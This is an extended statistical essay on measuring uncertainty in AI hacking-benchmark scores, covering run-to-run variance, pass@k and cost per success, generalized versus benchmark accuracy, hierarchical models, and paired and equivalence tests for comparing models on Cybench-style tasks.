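Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 set-ups ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within a set-up, the best and worst of the ten pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in one harness, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. Someone who ran each of two models only once could easily mistake a gap of 2 or 3 points for progress.

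The study used 500 software-repair tasks, not CTF tasks, and scores on a set of 40 would vary more. By the square-root rule from the previous section, the standard deviation would be √(500/40), or about 3.5, times as large. The study's typical standard deviation of 1.5 points would become 5.3 points, and the best and worst of ten runs would differ by about 16 points.

This estimate assumes that a model is as inconsistent on CTF tasks as on software repair. If a model solves a task with probability p, that task contributes p(1 − p) to the run-to-run variance. A task that the model always solves or always fails contributes nothing, and one that it solves half the time contributes the most. The noise therefore depends on how many tasks the model solves only some of the time. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* found that, in three runs of 100 data-processing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5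 had the same outcome every time on 93, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-3.2 did so on only 78 or 79.

Mustahsan and colleagues measure this inconsistency with the intraclass correlation, which the previous section applied to competitions. Here the groups are tasks, so a low value means that most of the variation is between repeated runs of the same task. The researchers ran most models 64 times per question on two benchmarks. Values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, whose questions require combining information from several documents.

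The lowest value was for GPT-4o on GAIA's 26 hardest questions. It answered 6.6% of them correctly, and about 70% of the variation came from differences between repeated runs. GPT-5 answered 44.2% of the same questions correctly and had a value of 0.63.

But a low intraclass correlation doesn't mean that the score varies a lot between runs. GPT-4o failed almost every time, so its results varied little from question to question or from run to run. Based on the published figures, the score from a single run through the 26 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points for GPT-4o and about 6 points for GPT-5, the model with the higher intraclass correlation. Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation rises too. That rule seems too strict, since a model that solved every task 95% of the time would have an intraclass correlation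 of zero.

The problem is older than language models. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recounts that researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) reported in 2018 that random variation made claimed improvements hard to interpret. In a recent case from cyber defence, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited a simulator in which automated defenders protect a company network from a scripted attacker. The defenders were trained by reinforcement learning and are not language models, but they also choose their actions by random draw.

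Rice and his co-authors ran one defender, KEEP, four times on the same 100 simulated attacks, changing only its random draws. Two of the runs differed by 14.9 reward points. KEEP's average score is about −191, so the gap is roughly 8% of its total loss. The first and second entries on the public leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. The official test script fixes the random numbers of the simulated network but not those of the defender, and the defender's draws accounted for 88.9% of the variance in a single simulated attack.

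A short test gave identical scores on two different machines when both sets of random numbers were fixed. Such repeatability is much harder to achieve with a language model on a provider's servers than with a small program on one's own computer. When Rice and colleagues instead made KEEP always take its most likely action, the counterpart of temperature 0 in a language model, its score fell from −187 to −552.

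### Repeated runs on hacking tasks

There is little published data on repeated runs of CTF tasks. In a joint exercise by government institutes, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that success rates on Cybench and another CTF set fluctuated across attempts. By contrast, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), which covers ten models on ten CTF challenges with three runs each, describes the run-to-run variance in its pilot tests as "generally low". Its scores give partial credit for each stage that a model completes, which reduces the difference in score between a near miss and a success.

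*MobileCybench* (2026) has more usable numbers, although its tasks are vulnerabilities in mobile apps rather than CTF challenges. Five AI agents each made two attempts at 50 configurations (a count inferred from the published rates), each combining an app, an attack setting and a level of access. Of the 250 pairs of attempts, 47 succeeded both times, 30 succeeded only once and 173 failed both times. The two attempts had different outcomes in 12% of pairs, so the average of p(1 − p) is about half of that, or 0.06. One run at each of 40 such tasks would then have a standard deviation of about 4 points, not far from the 5.3 points scaled down from software repair.

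Princeton University's leaderboard for Zhang and colleagues' Cybench tasks shows repeated runs as error bars that extend from a model's lowest score to its highest. Of the nine models listed, all from 2024 and early 2025, seven had a single run through the 40 tasks and so have no bar. The other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, had two runs each. Each model got the same score both times, 17.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.5% for GPT-4o mini, so their bars have zero width.

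Two runs of the same model can produce the same score by chance, so an error bar of zero width doesn't mean that the score is exact. If a model's count varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two tasks, two runs will agree exactly about one time in seven. The Wilson interval for 7 tasks out of 40 is 8.7% to 32.0%.

Bars like these are not confidence intervals, even when they have some width. With two runs, the bar misses the model's median score on those tasks whenever both runs land on the same side of it, which happens half the time. With three runs it misses 25% of the time. The bar also tends to grow as data accumulate, from about 1.1 standard deviations on average with two runs to 3.1 with ten, whereas a confidence interval shrinks. (The 2.2 to 6.0 points from software repair are ranges of this kind, over ten runs.)

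Two runs can also reach nearly the same success rate while solving noticeably different tasks, as *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) observes in its study of models that operate websites.

A standard deviation estimated from a handful of runs is itself imprecise. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning and optimisation tasks, reports a standard deviation of 6.5 points for a model's pass rate on the easy tasks, based on three runs. If pass rates are normally distributed across runs, as is usually assumed, those three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from half to six times that figure.

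### Success in at least one of several attempts

Many evaluators report pass@k, the probability that a model solves a task in at least one of k attempts. An evaluator could make exactly k runs and check whether any succeeded, as in the best-of-three Cybench scores mentioned earlier, but it is better to make more runs than that and use all of them. If a model made n runs at a task and c succeeded, the standard estimate is

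pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of this estimate over its tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to pick five runs from ten, and 56 of them include only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Calculating 1 − 0.8⁵ from the 20% success rate instead gives 67%. This method underestimates pass@5 on average, because overestimating the success rate raises the result by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. The formula with combinations is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many evaluations. With k = 1, it reduces to the ordinary pass rate, c/n.

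Two models can swap ranks as k grows. Suppose model A always solves 24 of 40 tasks and never solves the other 16. Model B always solves 12, has a 30% chance of solving each of another 24, and never solves the last 4.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 88% |

Model A leads by 12 points when each model gets one attempt per task and trails by 28 points when each gets ten. Both rankings are correct, because A is more reliable and B can solve more tasks given enough attempts.

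Some real models also gain more from retries than others. In the software-repair data, DeepSWE-preview at its usual temperature and Devstral-2 at temperature 0 scored 34.4% and 35.4% in the same harness. With five attempts, they reached 52.9% and about 60%. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on office software. The best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt, though the gain varied considerably between models.

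### Whether an attacker needs only one success

The usual argument for pass@k in security is that an attacker needs to break in only once, so the average over runs is the wrong measure. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If a model solves a challenge in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, an attacker who keeps trying will spend an average of $100 per success, which many criminals can afford.

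Irregular calculated the cost per success for two of its own challenges. In one, a leading model exploited a misused cryptographic scheme in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In the other, the model had to move through a network and exploit a recently published flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. The success rates alone would make both results look like near-total failure.

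The argument against the average is persuasive for attackers who can cheaply go after many targets, retry freely and face few consequences when they fail. Irregular accepts that it does not fit an attack on one well-guarded live system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders or close the way in. In that case, the chance of success within the first few attempts matters more than the cost. The choice between pass@1, pass@10 and cost per success therefore depends on which attacker the evaluator has in mind.

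An interval is still necessary, and pass@k can need more data than the average pass rate does. Suppose a model attempts each of 40 tasks ten times, with a 5% chance of success on each attempt. Random variation between runs gives its average pass rate a standard deviation of only 1.1 percentage points. Its true pass@10 is 40%, but the estimate from the same 400 runs has a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. When k equals the number of runs per task, a task counts as a success if any run succeeded and as a failure otherwise, so the 400 runs provide only 40 yes-or-no results.

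*Don't Pass@k*, by Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, raises the same objection. It found that pass@k gave unstable rankings when the number of runs was small, and it recommends replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. But its tests on real models use the ranking by average success as the reference, so they can't show that average success is what matters to an attacker. Its warning about noise still applies to anyone who chooses pass@k for other reasons.

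The five agents in *MobileCybench* had pass@2 rates from 20% to 38%. The Wilson interval is 11% to 33% for the lowest rate and 26% to 52% for the highest, so even these two intervals overlap. Overlap alone doesn't settle a comparison, as a later section explains. The question of whether agents can be ranked also comes up for cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where evaluators often allow ten attempts at a long attack.

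Cost per success is even less certain when successes are rare. Suppose the 1.7% in the cryptography challenge came from one success in 60 runs. A second success would have halved the estimated cost per success. These would be independent runs at a single task, so the Wilson formula applies directly and gives a success rate between 0.3% and 8.9%. At $3.81 per run, the cost per success could be between $43 and about $1,300, and the exact method puts the upper end at about $9,000.

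If every run fails, the formula divides by zero, but the evaluator can still calculate a lower bound on the cost per success. After 100 failed runs at $1 each, the exact 95% interval for the success rate extends to 3.6%, so a success might cost as little as $28. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, because $10,000 of failed attempts is much stronger evidence of a limit than $2 of failed attempts.

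## Whether the interval is about these tasks or about hacking tasks in general

A score can have no run-to-run variation and still be uncertain. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models taking a test of 100 true-or-false questions, where each model gives the same answers every time. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, so B is better on those 100 questions. But on another 100 questions of the same kind, either model's score would typically differ by about five, so B's lead is poor evidence that it is better at such questions in general.

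B leads in benchmark accuracy but may not lead in generalized accuracy. The distinction comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also has to account for which tasks happened to be in the benchmark.

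### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

Each task has a true success probability for a given model, which is the share of runs that would succeed if the runs went on forever. The between-task variance, B, is the spread of these probabilities across tasks. The within-task variance is the spread of results when the model repeats one task. For a task with success probability x it equals x(1 − x), and W is its average over the tasks. If an evaluator runs each of n tasks K times, Miller's formula for the variance of the pass rate is

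Variance = ( B + W/K ) / n

Averaging K runs of each task divides the within-task variance W by K but doesn't change the between-task variance B, because each task's true success probability stays the same. Averaging over n independent tasks then divides both terms by n, so the total variance is (B + W/K)/n. For benchmark accuracy, a repeat of the test would use the same tasks, so B drops out and the variance is W/(nK).

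Suppose a model always solves 16 of 40 tasks, never solves 8, and solves the other 16 half the time. Its expected pass rate is 60%. The squared distances of the tasks from 60% average 0.14, which is B. Only the 16 uncertain tasks contribute to W, at 0.25 each, so W is 16 × 0.25 / 40 = 0.10. These are the half-widths of the 95% intervals, in percentage points:

| Runs per task | Total runs | Tasks in general | These 40 tasks alone |
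|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 120 | 12.9 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 400 | 12.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 11.6 | 1.0 |

With one run per task, B + W is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the formula becomes the earlier p(1 − p)/n. The textbook interval for a single run through a benchmark is therefore an interval for tasks in general, and it is wider than necessary for the benchmark itself.

More runs on these 40 tasks cannot bring the half-width of the interval for tasks in general below 11.6 points. Running 80 such tasks once each would give a half-width of 10.7 points and take 80 runs, compared with 400 for ten passes through the 40 tasks. If the evaluator could use those 400 runs on 400 different tasks, the half-width would fall to 4.8 points.

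Extra runs still help when W is large compared with B. In one of Miller's examples, success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes W twice as large as B. Going from one run to two then cuts the variance by a third, going to four cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. For the 40 tasks above, the limit is 42%. Miller advises adding runs until W/K is much smaller than B and then stopping.

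*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured how variance splits between problems and repeated runs, using 99 programming problems with five runs each. For the median system, 74% of the variance lay between problems. At that share, even unlimited runs of each problem would narrow the interval for new problems by only about 14% compared with a single run.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) also tested the common mistake of computing the interval as if each run were a separate problem. The resulting interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. In the CTF example, treating 400 runs as 400 tasks gives a half-width of 4.8 points, but the correct half-width is 12.0 points for new tasks and 3.1 points for the fixed set.

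Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the limit either. Miller points out that it may turn within-task variance, which more runs can average out, into between-task variance. Suppose that at temperature 0 the 16 uncertain tasks split into 8 that the model always solves and 8 that it never solves. The pass rate is still 60%, but B rises to 0.24, and the half-width for tasks in general is 15.2 points regardless of the number of runs.

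### Computing the two intervals from results

To get the standard error for hacking tasks in general, the evaluator averages each task's runs, takes the standard deviation of the 40 averages, and divides it by √40. The result already includes both the variance between tasks and the variance between runs of the same task. To get the standard error for these tasks alone, the evaluator computes the variance among each task's runs (dividing by K − 1), averages it over the tasks, divides by the total number of runs, and takes the square root. This second method needs at least two runs per task, because variance can't be estimated from one run. Multiplying either standard error by 1.96 gives the half-width of the interval.

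One shortcut is to take the standard deviation of the K overall scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, this estimate was correct on average, but its variance was about 500 times that of the task-by-task estimate.

The calculation needs results for each task, and a published pass rate alone isn't enough. GPT-5.5, with its 94% on Cybench, failed about seven of its 117 runs. If those failures fell on seven different tasks, the standard error for tasks in general is 2.1 points. If the model failed two tasks every time and a third task once, it is 3.6 points. (At a score this high both figures are rough, for the reasons given in the section on small benchmarks.)

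Pass@k can also be estimated either for these tasks or for hacking tasks in general, and both estimates are harder to make. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) shows that when k is much larger than the number of runs, the data support only a lower bound on pass@k, even for a fixed benchmark. A model that failed a task in all ten runs may still have a small chance of solving it on each attempt, so it might succeed at least once in a thousand attempts.

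For new tasks, Qiu's correction for related tasks worked much less well for pass@16 than for the average pass rate. On mathematics problems from shared templates, the corrected 95% intervals for pass@16 contained the true value 85% of the time with 20 templates of five problems each, and 76% with 10 templates of ten problems each.

### Which accuracy a claim needs

Ye and Wang disagree about when the narrower interval is appropriate. Ye favors benchmark accuracy for reporting performance on a fixed, published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems, and generalized accuracy when the problems represent a wider population. Wang would use benchmark accuracy only where the particular questions matter in themselves, as with a driving theory test whose questions are public, or a famous unsolved problem. Wang objects to the published intervals for Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line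 tasks, because they cover only run-to-run variation.

For hacking benchmarks, Wang's position is more convincing. People restrict access to a model because they worry about systems outside the benchmark, not because the model can log in to MOTP's imitation website. A claim that one model is the better hacker therefore needs the wider interval. Benchmark accuracy is suited to narrower questions, such as whether an update to the harness changed the scores or whether a second laboratory can reproduce a result on the same tasks.

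The choice matters for the EU code's exemption for models that score no higher than a reference model. The exemption is about risk outside the benchmark, so the relevant margin is the one for hacking tasks in general. In the example above, ten runs per task would reduce that margin only from 15.2 to 12.0 points. But a developer could read the code's "negligible margin of error" as a condition on benchmark accuracy, and the same runs would reduce the margin for the benchmark's own tasks from 9.8 to 3.1 points.

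### How a hierarchical model works

The formulas above use each language model's results separately. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel or mixed model, analyses all the results together. ("Model" here means a set of equations, not a language model.)

The input is a table with one row per run. Each row records the language model, the task, and the result as a 1 or 0. The table can also have columns for the competition or the category.

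The equations then describe how likely each success was. Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs). These typically work with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because any log-odds value, however large or small, converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. The simplest version is

log-odds of success = skill of the language model − difficulty of the task

A language model with a skill of 1 has a 73% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of solving a task of difficulty 2.

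The next step is to treat the task difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, whose width the software estimates from the data. This allows conclusions about tasks outside the benchmark. The skills are not treated as random draws, and the method is called "mixed" because it combines the two treatments. They differ because, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), evaluators want conclusions about all the items they might have used, but they choose the models on purpose and generally don't want to generalize to a population of models.

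Because the difficulties share one curve, every task's results affect the estimates for the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. The arithmetic is easier to follow if we describe the success probabilities directly with a Beta distribution, as in the Bayesian interval. A Beta distribution with the average (60%) and between-task variance (0.14) of the 40-task example has the same effect as adding 0.71 imaginary runs to each task, 60% of them successful. A task with S successes in K runs then gets the estimate (S + 0.43)/(K + 0.71). The fewer runs a task has, the more its estimate depends on the other tasks. If every run fails, the estimate is 25% after one run, 12% after three and 4% after ten, rather than 0%.

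The software estimates a skill for each language model and a difficulty for each task, all with intervals. To get generalized accuracy, it averages the success probability over the whole difficulty curve. Using only a task of average difficulty would give the wrong answer. If the curve has a standard deviation of 2, a language model with a 73% chance of solving that task has a pass rate of about 65% over all tasks.

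### NIST's test on 22 language models

Keller and colleagues tried GLMMs on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, they compared the GLMM with two simpler methods, the textbook calculation and one that averages several trials per question, much like the task-by-task method above.

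All the methods gave similar accuracy estimates but intervals of different widths. For benchmark accuracy, the textbook intervals were much wider than necessary. For generalized accuracy, the textbook intervals were again the widest. Using several trials per question narrowed them, and the GLMM intervals were the narrowest.

The GLMMs also split the variance into between-question and within-question parts. One set of the tested models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether an argument is valid). On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their results varied more between questions. Two CTF benchmarks with the same pass rate could differ in the same way, so extra runs of each task would reduce the uncertainty more on one than on the other.

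NIST's condition for the narrower intervals is that the GLMM must be well specified. The simple version above assumes that a hard task is harder by the same amount for every language model, that difficulties follow a bell curve, and that the tasks are independent draws. CTF tasks could break all three assumptions. One language model may be good at cryptography and poor at web attacks, and tasks from the same competition tend to resemble each other. Extra terms in the equation can represent both patterns, but four competitions provide little evidence of how much competitions differ. There are some ways to check a GLMM's assumptions, but 40 tasks are a small sample for judging whether difficulties follow a bell curve. The width of a narrow GLMM interval on a benchmark like Cybench therefore depends partly on assumptions that nobody has tested there.

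### HiBayES

UK AISI's framework, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), takes the same approach in a Bayesian form. It groups repeated runs within tasks, tasks within subdomains, and subdomains within domains, and it can pool information across the members of each level. Luettgau and colleagues designed it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider t-tests and similar methods unreliable.

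The user writes down the equations and a prior for every unknown quantity. Using four separate chains, the software then draws thousands of possible sets of values, in proportion to how well each set fits the data and the priors together. It reports the narrowest range that contains 95% of the draws. If the chains settle on different answers, the fit has failed.

In one of their worked examples, which resembles CTF testing, Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, about ten times per task at each setting. On most tasks, a language model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. An ordinary binomial GLM fits such data poorly, so they used a beta-binomial, which lets each task's success probability vary according to a Beta distribution that can concentrate near both 0 and 1. The beta-binomial predicted the data better, and they recommend it for agentic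 evaluations in general. The CTF example with 16 tasks always solved and 8 never solved shows the same all-or-nothing pattern.

The published examples are a weak test of the claim about small data, because they have enough data that the choice of prior makes little difference. The coding and reasoning benchmarks have between 257 and 3,498 items each, and the GAIA example has only 165 tasks but 11,650 observations.

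With 40 tasks, the prior could determine the result. In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. The prior for the spread between domains put 95% of its weight below 0.2. The 8,025 items were enough to outweigh that prior, but with only 20 items per domain, it would have pulled the two estimates almost together.

Luettgau and colleagues answer the common complaint that priors are subjective by arguing that a prior is at least stated openly, so others can criticise it. They also recommend simulating data from the priors beforehand to check that the results look sensible. This defence is fair, provided evaluators publish their priors. With only a few dozen tasks, evaluators should also show how the interval changes under other reasonable priors.

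### What population a CTF benchmark could stand for

Everything about generalized accuracy rests on the assumption that the tasks are a random sample from a larger population. Miller describes that population as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". The creators of a benchmark hardly ever take a random sample. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 27.0% used convenience sampling, meaning that they took items that were easy to get, and that only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. (Stratified sampling draws at random within categories.)

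CTF benchmarks such as Cybench and CTFTiny also consist of deliberately chosen tasks. The tasks come from competitions, whose organisers had already selected for puzzles that are fun and solvable in a weekend. They could not have been drawn at random from all hacking tasks, because no list of those exists.

A larger benchmark doesn't correct for biased task selection. Suppose a language model can solve 60% of some population of tasks, and the benchmark's creators, who want a challenging test, are twice as likely to pick a task it fails as one it solves. Its expected score is then 43%. With 40 tasks, the interval around that score is about 28% to 58%, which ends just below the true 60%. With 400 tasks chosen the same way, the interval is 38% to 48%, which is narrower but further from 60%. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports this effect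 in an experiment where responses that people had rejected were about twice as likely to be picked as other responses. As the sample grew, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell well below 95%.

A generalized interval for a benchmark like Cybench can still estimate how much the score would change if the same people repeated their selection process and ended up with different tasks. An interval for benchmark accuracy leaves out this uncertainty. If a lead disappears within the generalized interval, it depends on which tasks happened to be chosen and should not be presented as a lead in hacking ability. Even a lead that remains holds only for tasks of that kind, and extending it to attacks on real networks requires a separate argument.

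Evaluators can give the interval a more literal meaning by sampling at random from a bank of tasks that does exist. If the bank has N tasks and the evaluator draws n of them, the variance of the pass rate is approximately

( (1 − n/N) × B + W/K ) / n

The formula gives the variance for benchmark accuracy when n equals N, because the B term vanishes, and the variance for generalized accuracy when N is very large. For 40 random tasks from the 200 in NYU CTF Bench, with ten runs each and the same B and W as before, the half-width is 10.8 points instead of 12.0. This interval is for the score on all 200 tasks, which can be checked. It doesn't cover tasks from outside the one competition series that supplied them.

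Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, make the same point about agent leaderboards. Even if results carry over to new tasks like those in a benchmark, that doesn't establish that the benchmark represents all real-world uses. They estimated how reliably such leaderboards rank language models, on a scale where 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between the models. For the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability was about 0.44 when all the tasks came from one benchmark and 0.75 when they were spread over nine. None of the nine benchmarks tests hacking, so the figures may not transfer. But they suggest that an evaluator who can run 40 tasks and wants to know about hacking in general should take them from several unrelated sources.

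## How to tell whether one model beats, matches or trails another

Evaluation reports often show each model's pass rate with an error bar. When the scores are independent, two pass rates can differ significantly even if their bars overlap. Many readers compare the bars by eye and wrongly conclude from any overlap that the models don't differ.

Suppose two pass rates are independent estimates, each with standard error s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s to either side of its score, so the intervals overlap until the gap between the scores reaches 3.92s. Variances of independent estimates add, so the standard error of the gap is √(s² + s²), or about 1.41s. This is less than 2s because the two estimates are seldom far off in opposite directions at once. The gap is therefore significant once it exceeds 1.96 × 1.41s, or about 2.8s, even though the intervals still overlap at that point.

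So any gap between 2.8s and 3.9s is significant even though the intervals overlap. For two models that each solve around 60% of 40 tasks, s is 7.7 points, so this range is about 21 to 30 points. Requiring the intervals to separate amounts to testing at the 0.6% level instead of the usual 5%.

Another shortcut, checking whether one model's score lies inside the other model's interval, errs in the opposite direction. Any gap larger than 1.96s counts as a difference, but two equally good models would differ by that much about 17% of the time.

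The remedy is to compute a single interval for the gap between the two scores and check whether it contains zero. For independent scores, Miller gives this interval as the gap ± 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²). A reader can calculate it from two separate reports, even if each laboratory used a different random selection of tasks.

### Two models on the same 40 tasks

When both models attempt the same tasks, there is a better method. Suppose models A and B each get one run at the same 40 tasks, with these results:

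| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 22 | 6 |
| **A fails** | 2 | 10 |

A solves 28 tasks (70%) and B solves 24 (60%). Their standard errors are 7.2 and 7.7 points, so the formula for independent scores gives the 10-point gap a standard error of 10.6 points and a 95% interval of plus or minus 21 points.

That calculation ignores the fact that the two models faced the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores go up and the gap barely changes. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference on each task first. In the example, the difference is +1 on six tasks, −1 on two and 0 on the other 32. The average is still 10 points, but its standard error now comes from the spread of the 40 differences. If A alone solves b tasks out of n and B alone solves c, it is

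SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

For b = 6 and c = 2, the standard error is 6.9 points, so the interval is 10 plus or minus 13.5 points, or −3.5 to +23.5. Pairing makes the interval about a third narrower with no extra runs, but it still contains zero.

With only eight disagreements, the bell curve behind this interval is a rough approximation, which an exact test avoids. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that McNemar published in 1947. The test ignores the tasks on which the models agree and treats each disagreement as a coin toss, which A should win about half the time if the models are equally good. Eight fair tosses split 6–2 or more unevenly, in either direction, with probability 2 × (28 + 8 + 1)/256, or 0.29, so a 6–2 split is poor evidence that A is better.

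Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version, which would give 0.14 here, because they only want to know whether a compressed model is worse than its original. In a ranking, either model could come out ahead, so the two-sided figure is the right one unless the evaluator committed to testing one direction before seeing the results.

The exact test is conservative when disagreements are few. With eight disagreements, only an 8–0 split is significant (7–1 gives p = 0.07), and equal models produce an 8–0 split less than 1% of the time. McNemar's original approximation gives p = 0.16 for the 6–2 split, so neither version of the test comes close to the 0.05 threshold there.

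Pairing reduces the standard error more when the models agree on more questions. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing inflates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 for a compressed model that gets about half of its answers right and disagrees with its original on 10% of questions. In the CTF example, the factor is 1.5. Models from different developers usually agree less than a model and its compressed copy, so pairing is likely to help less when ranking them.

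McNemar's test needs a single pass or fail per task. If each task had several runs, the evaluator can average them and apply Miller's method to the differences between the averages. Miller also asks evaluators to publish the correlation r between the two models' task scores, because readers can then compute the paired standard error themselves:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B

In the example r is 0.58, which gives 6.9 points again.

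Pairing also reduces the problem caused by tasks coming from the same competition. A competition that is hard for both models lowers both scores without changing the gap between them. But if only one of the models trained on published solutions to that competition, the differences between their scores on its tasks will still be correlated. Four competitions are too few to estimate that effect, just as they were too few for a single pass rate.

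### What the totals alone can settle

Most reports give only each model's total, but a reader can't run McNemar's test without knowing how many tasks exactly one of the two models solved. If A solved 28 of 40 tasks and B solved 24, that number could be as low as 4, which would mean A solved everything B did, or as high as 28.

With one run per task, a lead of fewer than six tasks can't be significant at the 5% level under the exact test. For a given lead, the evidence is strongest when the leading model solves every task that only one of the two models solves. Even then, a 5–0 split gives a two-sided probability of 0.0625, while a 6–0 split gives 0.03. On a 40-task benchmark, six tasks are 15 percentage points.

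In the original Cybench evaluation, Zhang and colleagues compared eight models on 40 tasks. With one attempt per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with seven tasks solved, and Llama 3 70B Chat came last with two. The largest gap among the 28 pairs of models is therefore five tasks, so the exact test can't rank any model above another.

The eight models may still differ in ability. Zhang and colleagues also recorded partial credit, the share of a task's guided steps that a model completed, which could reveal differences that flag counts are too coarse to show. On that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 0.257 and Llama 3 70B Chat 0.068. But the order of two models is unreliable if it changes with the scoring rule, as it does for OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. o1-preview is ahead on partial credit, at 0.223 against 0.198, but it captured four flags and GPT-4o captured five.

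Stronger models have the same problem at the other end of the scale. *CT0* (2026) reports earlier tests on 33 Cybench challenges, with three attempts at each, in which a model called alias3 solved 28 and GPT-5.5 solved 27. The paper concludes that this procedure no longer separates the strongest models, so it switches to 171 guided subtasks made from all 40 Cybench tasks, with one attempt at each. The strongest comparison model scored 56.1% on these, which leaves room to see differences again.

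But the 171 subtasks are not independent, because a model that misunderstands one of the 40 challenges will probably fail several of its subtasks. Miller gives a version of the paired formula that accounts for this by adding up the differences within each challenge before measuring their spread. It treats the data as 40 groups, which is far more workable than four.

### No difference, or no evidence of one

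After the 6–2 split, an evaluator can accurately write that the test did not show A to be better than B, but not that B matches A, because the interval also includes a 20-point lead for A. If failing to detect a difference counted as a match, every pair of models would match in a small enough evaluation, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) points out.

To show that models A and B match, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the evaluator sets an equivalence margin m, the largest gap at which two models still count as equally capable. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that A is better by m or more and the other of the hypothesis that A is worse by m or more. If the evaluator can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the models are equivalent within m.

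In practice this means checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −m and +m. (It is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail.) For the example, the 90% interval is 10 plus or minus 11.3 points, or −1.3 to +21.3. With a margin of 5 points:

| Claim | What the data must show | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A exceeds B | 95% interval entirely above 0 | Not supported (−3.5 to +23.5) |
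| A matches B | 90% interval entirely between −5 and +5 | Not supported (−1.3 to +21.3) |
| A is less than 5 points worse than B | 90% interval entirely above −5 | Supported |

So the data support the last claim, which statisticians call non-inferiority, but not superiority or equivalence. Exact binomial limits lower the bottom of the interval from −1.3 to about −4, which is still above −5. Saying that one model "matches or exceeds" another is also a claim of non-inferiority, so it needs a margin too.

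The EU code's exemption for a model that scores no higher than a reference model is the same test in the opposite direction. Suppose the two models get the same result on 40 tasks and split the remaining eight, each solving four that the other fails. Their scores are equal, but the upper end of the 90% interval for the difference is 11.6 points, so the new model could plausibly be 11 points better at tasks of this kind. A tie on a small benchmark therefore doesn't show that the difference is negligible.

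*Code World Model Preparedness Report* claims that CWM is comparable to other models, and the same arithmetic applies to that claim. CWM and Qwen3-Coder each solved 10 of the 40 Cybench tasks. If their results differed on eight tasks, the tie would show only that their true pass rates are within about 12 points of each other, which is almost half of each model's 25% score.

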